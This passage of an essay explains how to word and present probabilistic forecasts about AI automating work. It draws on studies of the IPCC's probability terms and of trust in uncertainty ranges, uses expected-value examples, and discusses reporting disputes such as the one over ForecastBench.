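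The record is therefore a good reason to raise estimates of what AI will be able to do at a desk, particularly where answers are easy to check. It is of little use for forecasting physical work, which takes up almost half of US working time, because Musk's prediction about robotaxis was the only one of these forecasts about robots. It has only a limited effect on forecasts of what employers will do. The imaginary forecaster gave an 80 per cent chance that AI will be able to do half of all work in tests by the end of 2030, and a 19 per cent chance that employers will have handed the work over. If, before the surprises of 2026, she had given AI only a 50 per cent chance of passing the tests, her chance of a handover would still have been 12 per cent.

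## How should such a forecast be written and reported?

A forecast is easiest to understand if it gives the probability as a number and states, right beside it, whose forecast it is and exactly what would have to happen for it to come true. Experiments with climate reports and news articles support much of this advice, although none used a forecast about AI and work.

### Words or numbers

Some official bodies express probabilities in words with fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability above 66 per cent, "unlikely" for one below 33 per cent and "very unlikely" for one below 10 per cent. The US intelligence community's standards for analysts define "unlikely" as 20 to 45 per cent, so a 30 per cent chance is "unlikely" on both scales.

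Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's words for probability as intended. They asked 223 people from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability the panel meant in each. One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third group saw the IPCC's numerical range beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

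When the sentences expressed probabilities only in words, 53 per cent of participants' estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions. Adding numerical ranges reduced this to 41 per cent. A quarter of participants thought "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90 per cent, meant less than 70 per cent.

Without ranges, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33 per cent. With ranges, the medians were 24 per cent for "unlikely" and 17 per cent for "very unlikely". If a journalist gave no range and wrote that AI was "very unlikely" to automate half of work by 2030, meaning a 5 per cent chance, many readers might guess a figure close to 30 per cent.

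(The sentences may have made these two terms look worse than they are. The researchers had rewritten several of them to include "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and some ended up with double negatives, such as one about how unlikely it is that storms will not become stronger.)

The table of definitions did not help much. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each word could mean. Leaving out "more likely than not", only 6 per cent of these ranges agreed fully with the IPCC's among people without the table, and 14 per cent among people who had it. Readers may likewise misunderstand a forecast that defines AGI or "automation" in a footnote.

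A later study led by Budescu repeated the test in 24 countries. Fordham University reports that adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. Even with the numbers shown, only 40 per cent of people gave a percentage that matched the IPCC's definition, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma. Budescu attributed this to some people being unable to fully suppress their own view of how probable the event is. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped could easily misread a forecast about work for the same reason.

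Organisations also disagree about what words like "likely" mean. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, describes an agency that used "likely" for 80 to 100 per cent. Sherman Kent tried to standardise such words for US intelligence analysts, but failed because people understand them so differently. Intelligence analysts still call a 40 per cent chance "unlikely", while the IPCC calls it "about as likely as not".

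Words have one advantage, which is that experts who disagree about the exact probability can endorse the same sentence. Budescu and colleagues therefore recommend using a word and a range together, with a narrower range where the evidence is better. Budescu (2016) later gave the IPCC the example of "Likely (65%-75%)". But if a survey has produced a figure, such as 30 per cent, there is little reason to replace it with a word.

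They also recommend defining the event as precisely as possible. One IPCC sentence was about a "large abrupt" change in ocean circulation, and readers could disagree about what counts as large as well as how probable it was. Readers could also disagree about what counts as "half of economically valuable work", even if the probability is written as "30 per cent" instead of "unlikely".

### When an unlikely event deserves a precaution

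A forecaster can fairly call a 30 per cent chance "unlikely", since the forecaster thinks the event is more than twice as likely not to happen as to happen. But readers may take the word to mean that they can ignore the event. Whether to prepare for something depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is.

Suppose an event with probability $p$ would cause a loss $L$, and a precaution that costs $C$ would prevent the whole loss. On average the precaution saves $pL$, so it is worth buying if

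$$C < pL$$

With a 30 per cent chance, a precaution is worth its cost when that cost is below 30 per cent of the loss.

An imaginary college, for example, is about to sign a long lease on a building for office-skills courses. If AI is doing half of all work by the end of 2030, the classrooms will be empty and the college will lose £1 million in rent. For £250,000, the landlord will add a clause that lets the college leave early at no further cost. The average loss without the clause is £300,000, so the college should pay for it.

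If the forecast had given only the word "unlikely", the college couldn't have decided, because the clause would have been worth anything up to £330,000 on the IPCC's scale and between £200,000 and £450,000 on the intelligence scale.

The calculation assumes that the college loses the money if AI reaches one half and not otherwise. But its courses might also fail if AI automated only 40 per cent of work, or took over office work and little else. If there is a 20 per cent chance of losing the rent even when AI falls short of half, the total chance of a loss is

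$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

and the clause is worth up to £440,000. If the clause saves only half of the rent, on the other hand, the original limit of £300,000 falls to £150,000.

The rule also treats a 30 per cent chance of losing £1 million as being as bad as a certain loss of £300,000. A college that would go bankrupt if it lost £1 million should be willing to pay more. And the rule assumes the college has to decide now. If the landlord would sell the same clause for the same price in 2028, the college would do better to wait and see how AI develops.

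By contrast, Sarma and colleagues' advice to planners in their April 2026 review of AGI forecasts is to prepare for plausible and serious scenarios, as governments do for terrorist attacks, instead of debating precise probabilities. This makes sense for cheap precautions. If the clause cost £50,000, the college should buy it at any probability above 5 per cent, so it wouldn't matter whether the experts said 15 or 30. At £250,000, the threshold is 25 per cent, so the college would need a probability estimate to decide.

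They also point out that a probability alone doesn't show whether a decision would change it. A government may care less about the 30 per cent than about what the figure would be if it invested more or regulated differently, so they recommend conditional forecasts.

### Do ranges cost trust?

Writers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they worry that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers do lose trust, in five experiments with 5,780 people.

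In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text with an official estimate, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed in the UK. Some saw only the estimate. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop with the range could easily have been due to chance.

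In the first four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague sentence. The range hardly changed trust in the people who produced the number. The comparison is a little unfair to verbal caveats, because the sentence gave no idea how much higher or lower the figure might be, although many real caveats are just as vague.

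The last experiment surveyed 1,531 readers of a live article about unemployment on the BBC News website. Some readers saw the rate given as 3.9 per cent "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. Adding only the word "estimated" had no clear effect on how uncertain readers thought the figure was.

Forecasts about AI need much wider ranges than unemployment rates do. One experiment tested a very wide range, for a fall in unemployment of 116,000 ("range between 17,000 and 215,000"). The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number when people also saw the central estimate, but trust fell when they saw only the two ends.

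This suggests a small improvement to LEAP's best-known forecast about work. In their abstract, Murphy and colleagues write that the median expert "foresees" that AI will assist in 18 per cent of US work hours by 2030. The sentence is clear about who is forecasting, which hours count and that the forecast is about use. Adding "and a 50 per cent chance that the figure will be between 9 and 28" would improve it, because readers of the abstract can't otherwise tell how unsure the typical expert is.

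All five experiments were about facts that somebody could in principle already know, such as how many people are unemployed. Readers may respond differently to forecasts, though they presumably expect forecasts to be uncertain, so a range should surprise them less. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, which covers the same experiments, concludes that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public is "fine". In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, Anne Marthe van der Bles warns that people may feel misled when uncertain estimates "get reported as absolutes".

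### Frequencies and charts

Writing "3 in 10" instead of "30 per cent" helps only if the writer explains what the ten things are. A doctor can say that a drug causes a problem in three of every ten patients, but a forecast about 2030 has no such group to count, so a reader could take "3 in 10" to mean three in ten jobs or three in ten experts.

A writer could instead ask readers to imagine ten futures: "In three of ten futures that the experts consider equally likely, AI has automated at least half of work." The wording is slightly odd, but it is hard to misread as a forecast about 30 per cent of jobs. A woman in the survey about rain explained a 30 per cent chance in much this way without prompting.

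If a text gives several chances, they should all be out of the same number. "30 in 100, 10 in 100 and 4 in 100" is easier to compare than "3 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 25". It is also safer to report very small chances in the form the experts used, because the 2022 survey about human extinction got very different answers when it asked for percentages than when it asked for "1 in X".

Charts have the advantage of showing the whole forecast at once. One simple kind uses 20 dots, each worth 5 per cent of the probability. This invented forecast for the end of 2030 gives a 30 per cent chance to one half or more:

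| Share of work AI has automated | Chance | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a quarter | 30% | ●●●●●● |
| A quarter to just under half | 40% | ●●●●●●●● |
| Half to just under three quarters | 20% | ●●●● |
| Three quarters or more | 10% | ●● |

The chart shows the 30 per cent as a number of dots (the six in the bottom two rows) and the half as a position, so readers should find the two hard to confuse. It would also show how much the forecasts of the imaginary forecasters A and B differ, although both say 30 per cent. A, who thinks everything depends on one breakthrough, would have 14 dots in the top row and six in the bottom one. B, who expects steady progress, would have 14 in the second row and six in the third.

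Budescu and colleagues and van der Bles and colleagues tested text rather than charts, so this reasoning, not their results, supports using dots. The caption of any chart with a shaded band has to explain what the band means, since a reader could easily mistake a band like the one in the AI Impacts survey's charts for the range of experts' opinions.

### Rewriting the example

The example sentence is "There is a 30 per cent chance of automating half of economically valuable work by 2030." Every detail added to it below is invented.

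The first addition is who gave the forecast, and when:

> In November 2026, 200 AI researchers gave, on average, a 30 per cent chance of automating half of economically valuable work by 2030.

The next version replaces "economically valuable work" with something that researchers could measure, and gives an exact date:

> In November 2026, 200 AI researchers gave, on average, a 30 per cent chance that by 31 December 2030 AI will have automated at least half of the hours that people in the US were paid to work in 2026, including physical work.

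"Automated" is still ambiguous. If the survey asked about ability, the sentence should make that clear:

> In November 2026, 200 AI researchers gave, on average, a 30 per cent chance that by 31 December 2030 AI will be able to do at least half of the work that filled people's paid hours in the US in 2026, including physical work. AI counts as able to do the work if it can do it as well as an experienced worker and at no greater cost, whether or not employers use it.

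A writer can't choose between "will be able to do" and "will do" after the survey, because the researchers would probably have given a much lower figure for the second. If the survey didn't specify which, the writer should tell readers so rather than guess, since a guess would make the forecast look more precise than it is.

The other 70 per cent and the disagreement between the researchers need two more sentences:

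> The researchers gave a 70 per cent chance that AI will be able to do less than half of the work. A quarter of them put the chance of reaching half at 10 per cent or lower, and another quarter put it at 50 per cent or higher.

Finally, a small table can give the average chances for other shares and dates:

| Share of work AI will be able to do | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
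|---|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 45% | 70% | 90% |
| At least half | 12% | 30% | 60% |
| At least three quarters | 3% | 10% | 35% |

The table changes the impression that the original sentence gives. A reader who saw only the 30 per cent might conclude that these researchers don't expect AI to be able to do half of work, but in fact they think it will probably be able to by 2035. The reader can also subtract one row from another. The chance that AI will be able to do at least half but less than three quarters by the end of 2030 is 20 per cent. (This works because the figures are averages. With medians, the result might not match the median researcher's view.)

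### How institutions report timelines

Sarma and colleagues show how difficult it is even for careful writers to report forecasts well. Their review advises readers not to treat forecasts as "point estimates to optimize around", and it usefully distinguishes when an AI system first has an ability from when that ability is widely used and when it affects society. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. They also note that Metaculus' AGI forecast of about 2033 uses a definition that is easier to meet than many others.

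But the review's summary, which is probably all that many officials will read, gives 2047 as the median date for high-level machine intelligence in the most recent large survey "as of this writing in early 2026". It mentions only in a footnote that the researchers answered in 2023, so a reader who skips it would naturally assume that 2047 was what experts believed in 2026.

The summary also describes the full automation of labour, forecast for 2116, as requiring economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility, not adoption. This mistake makes the 69-year gap between the two dates look like the time employers will need to start using AI.

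The review also defines high-level machine intelligence in two ways. The summary's definition covers every task, as the 2023 survey's did. Later chapters use Müller and Bostrom's older definition, which is easier to meet because it covers only most professions, and one of those chapters applies it to the 2023 results. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers say they had to correct drafts that "conflated distinct concepts", but they may have missed this case.

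Dates also matter because official reports go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review by a large international group of experts, came out in January 2025 and needed updates that October and November because AI had advanced too fast for an annual report. A second edition followed in February 2026. A forecast in such a report needs both the survey date and the publication date.

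Some institutions don't give probabilities. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035. It found that 46 per cent expect the ability to develop the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors, while 54 per cent expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. The article consistently and correctly describes these figures as shares of respondents. But they don't show how probable the typical expert thinks either outcome is, which a government would need to know when deciding how much to spend on preparing for the second.

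### A dispute about a summary

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's fifth round and a blog post summarising it. For one question, respondents predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting ability. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In the blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on this kind of progress.

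Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected to that description in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It pointed out that a passage in the full report, missing from the blog post, explained that many forecasters doubted what a win for AI would mean. ForecastBench compares new AI systems with a human result from 2024, and many of its questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where AI has an advantage. It also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one might eventually beat the human result by luck.

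A superforecaster could therefore have answered 2028 because the test seemed easy to beat, without being especially optimistic about AI. In that case, "bullish" would be misleading, even though 2028 is the correct median.

The complaint is only partly fair, because the blog post did say that the achievement's significance "is debated", and Good Judgment itself quotes that sentence. Good Judgment also doesn't say how many superforecasters had these doubts, and one of those it quotes thought the test would be very hard for AI to pass. The company also has a commercial reason to play down AI's forecasting ability. Still, the blog post didn't explain what the debate was about, and a short clause such as "partly because some think the test favours AI" would have been enough.

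In the summer the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. If so, even their own forecast of 2028 may turn out to be too late, though AI would still have to beat them, not just match them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that a similar announcement by the institute on social media put its caveats so deep in the thread that casual readers would miss them.

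### How much detail is enough

The full rewrite of the example takes several sentences and a table, and many people won't read it all. Detail can confuse even specialists. Some of LEAP's panellists seem to have misread the question about rapid progress, which was three and a half pages long. Readers who could open the IPCC's table of definitions did only slightly better than those who couldn't.

But short versions of forecasts have caused most of the problems. The Forecasting Research Institute put 2050 in a heading as the median forecast for AGI and stated the condition only in the text below. The review by Sarma and colleagues gave 2047 in the main text of its summary and the year of the survey in a footnote. In both cases, as in the dispute about ForecastBench, the information was available, but many readers would miss it.

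Adding just "if it arrives before 2100" would have corrected the heading, and adding "in 2023" would have made the main text of the summary clear. A writer can therefore keep the text short by including the words that prevent the worst misunderstandings and moving the rest to a table. In the example, the most important words are "be able to", because a 30 per cent chance is an ordinary forecast of what AI could do but an extreme forecast of workers losing their jobs.

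A short version of the invented forecast might be:

> AI researchers surveyed in November 2026 think AI probably won't be able to do half of US paid work by the end of 2030, but they give it a 30 per cent chance.

This version is about twice as long as the original sentence. It leaves out the standard of quality, the cost and the disagreement between researchers, so it still needs the full version beneath it. But someone who reads only this version will know whose forecast it is, and won't think that AI is certain to automate 30 per cent of jobs.
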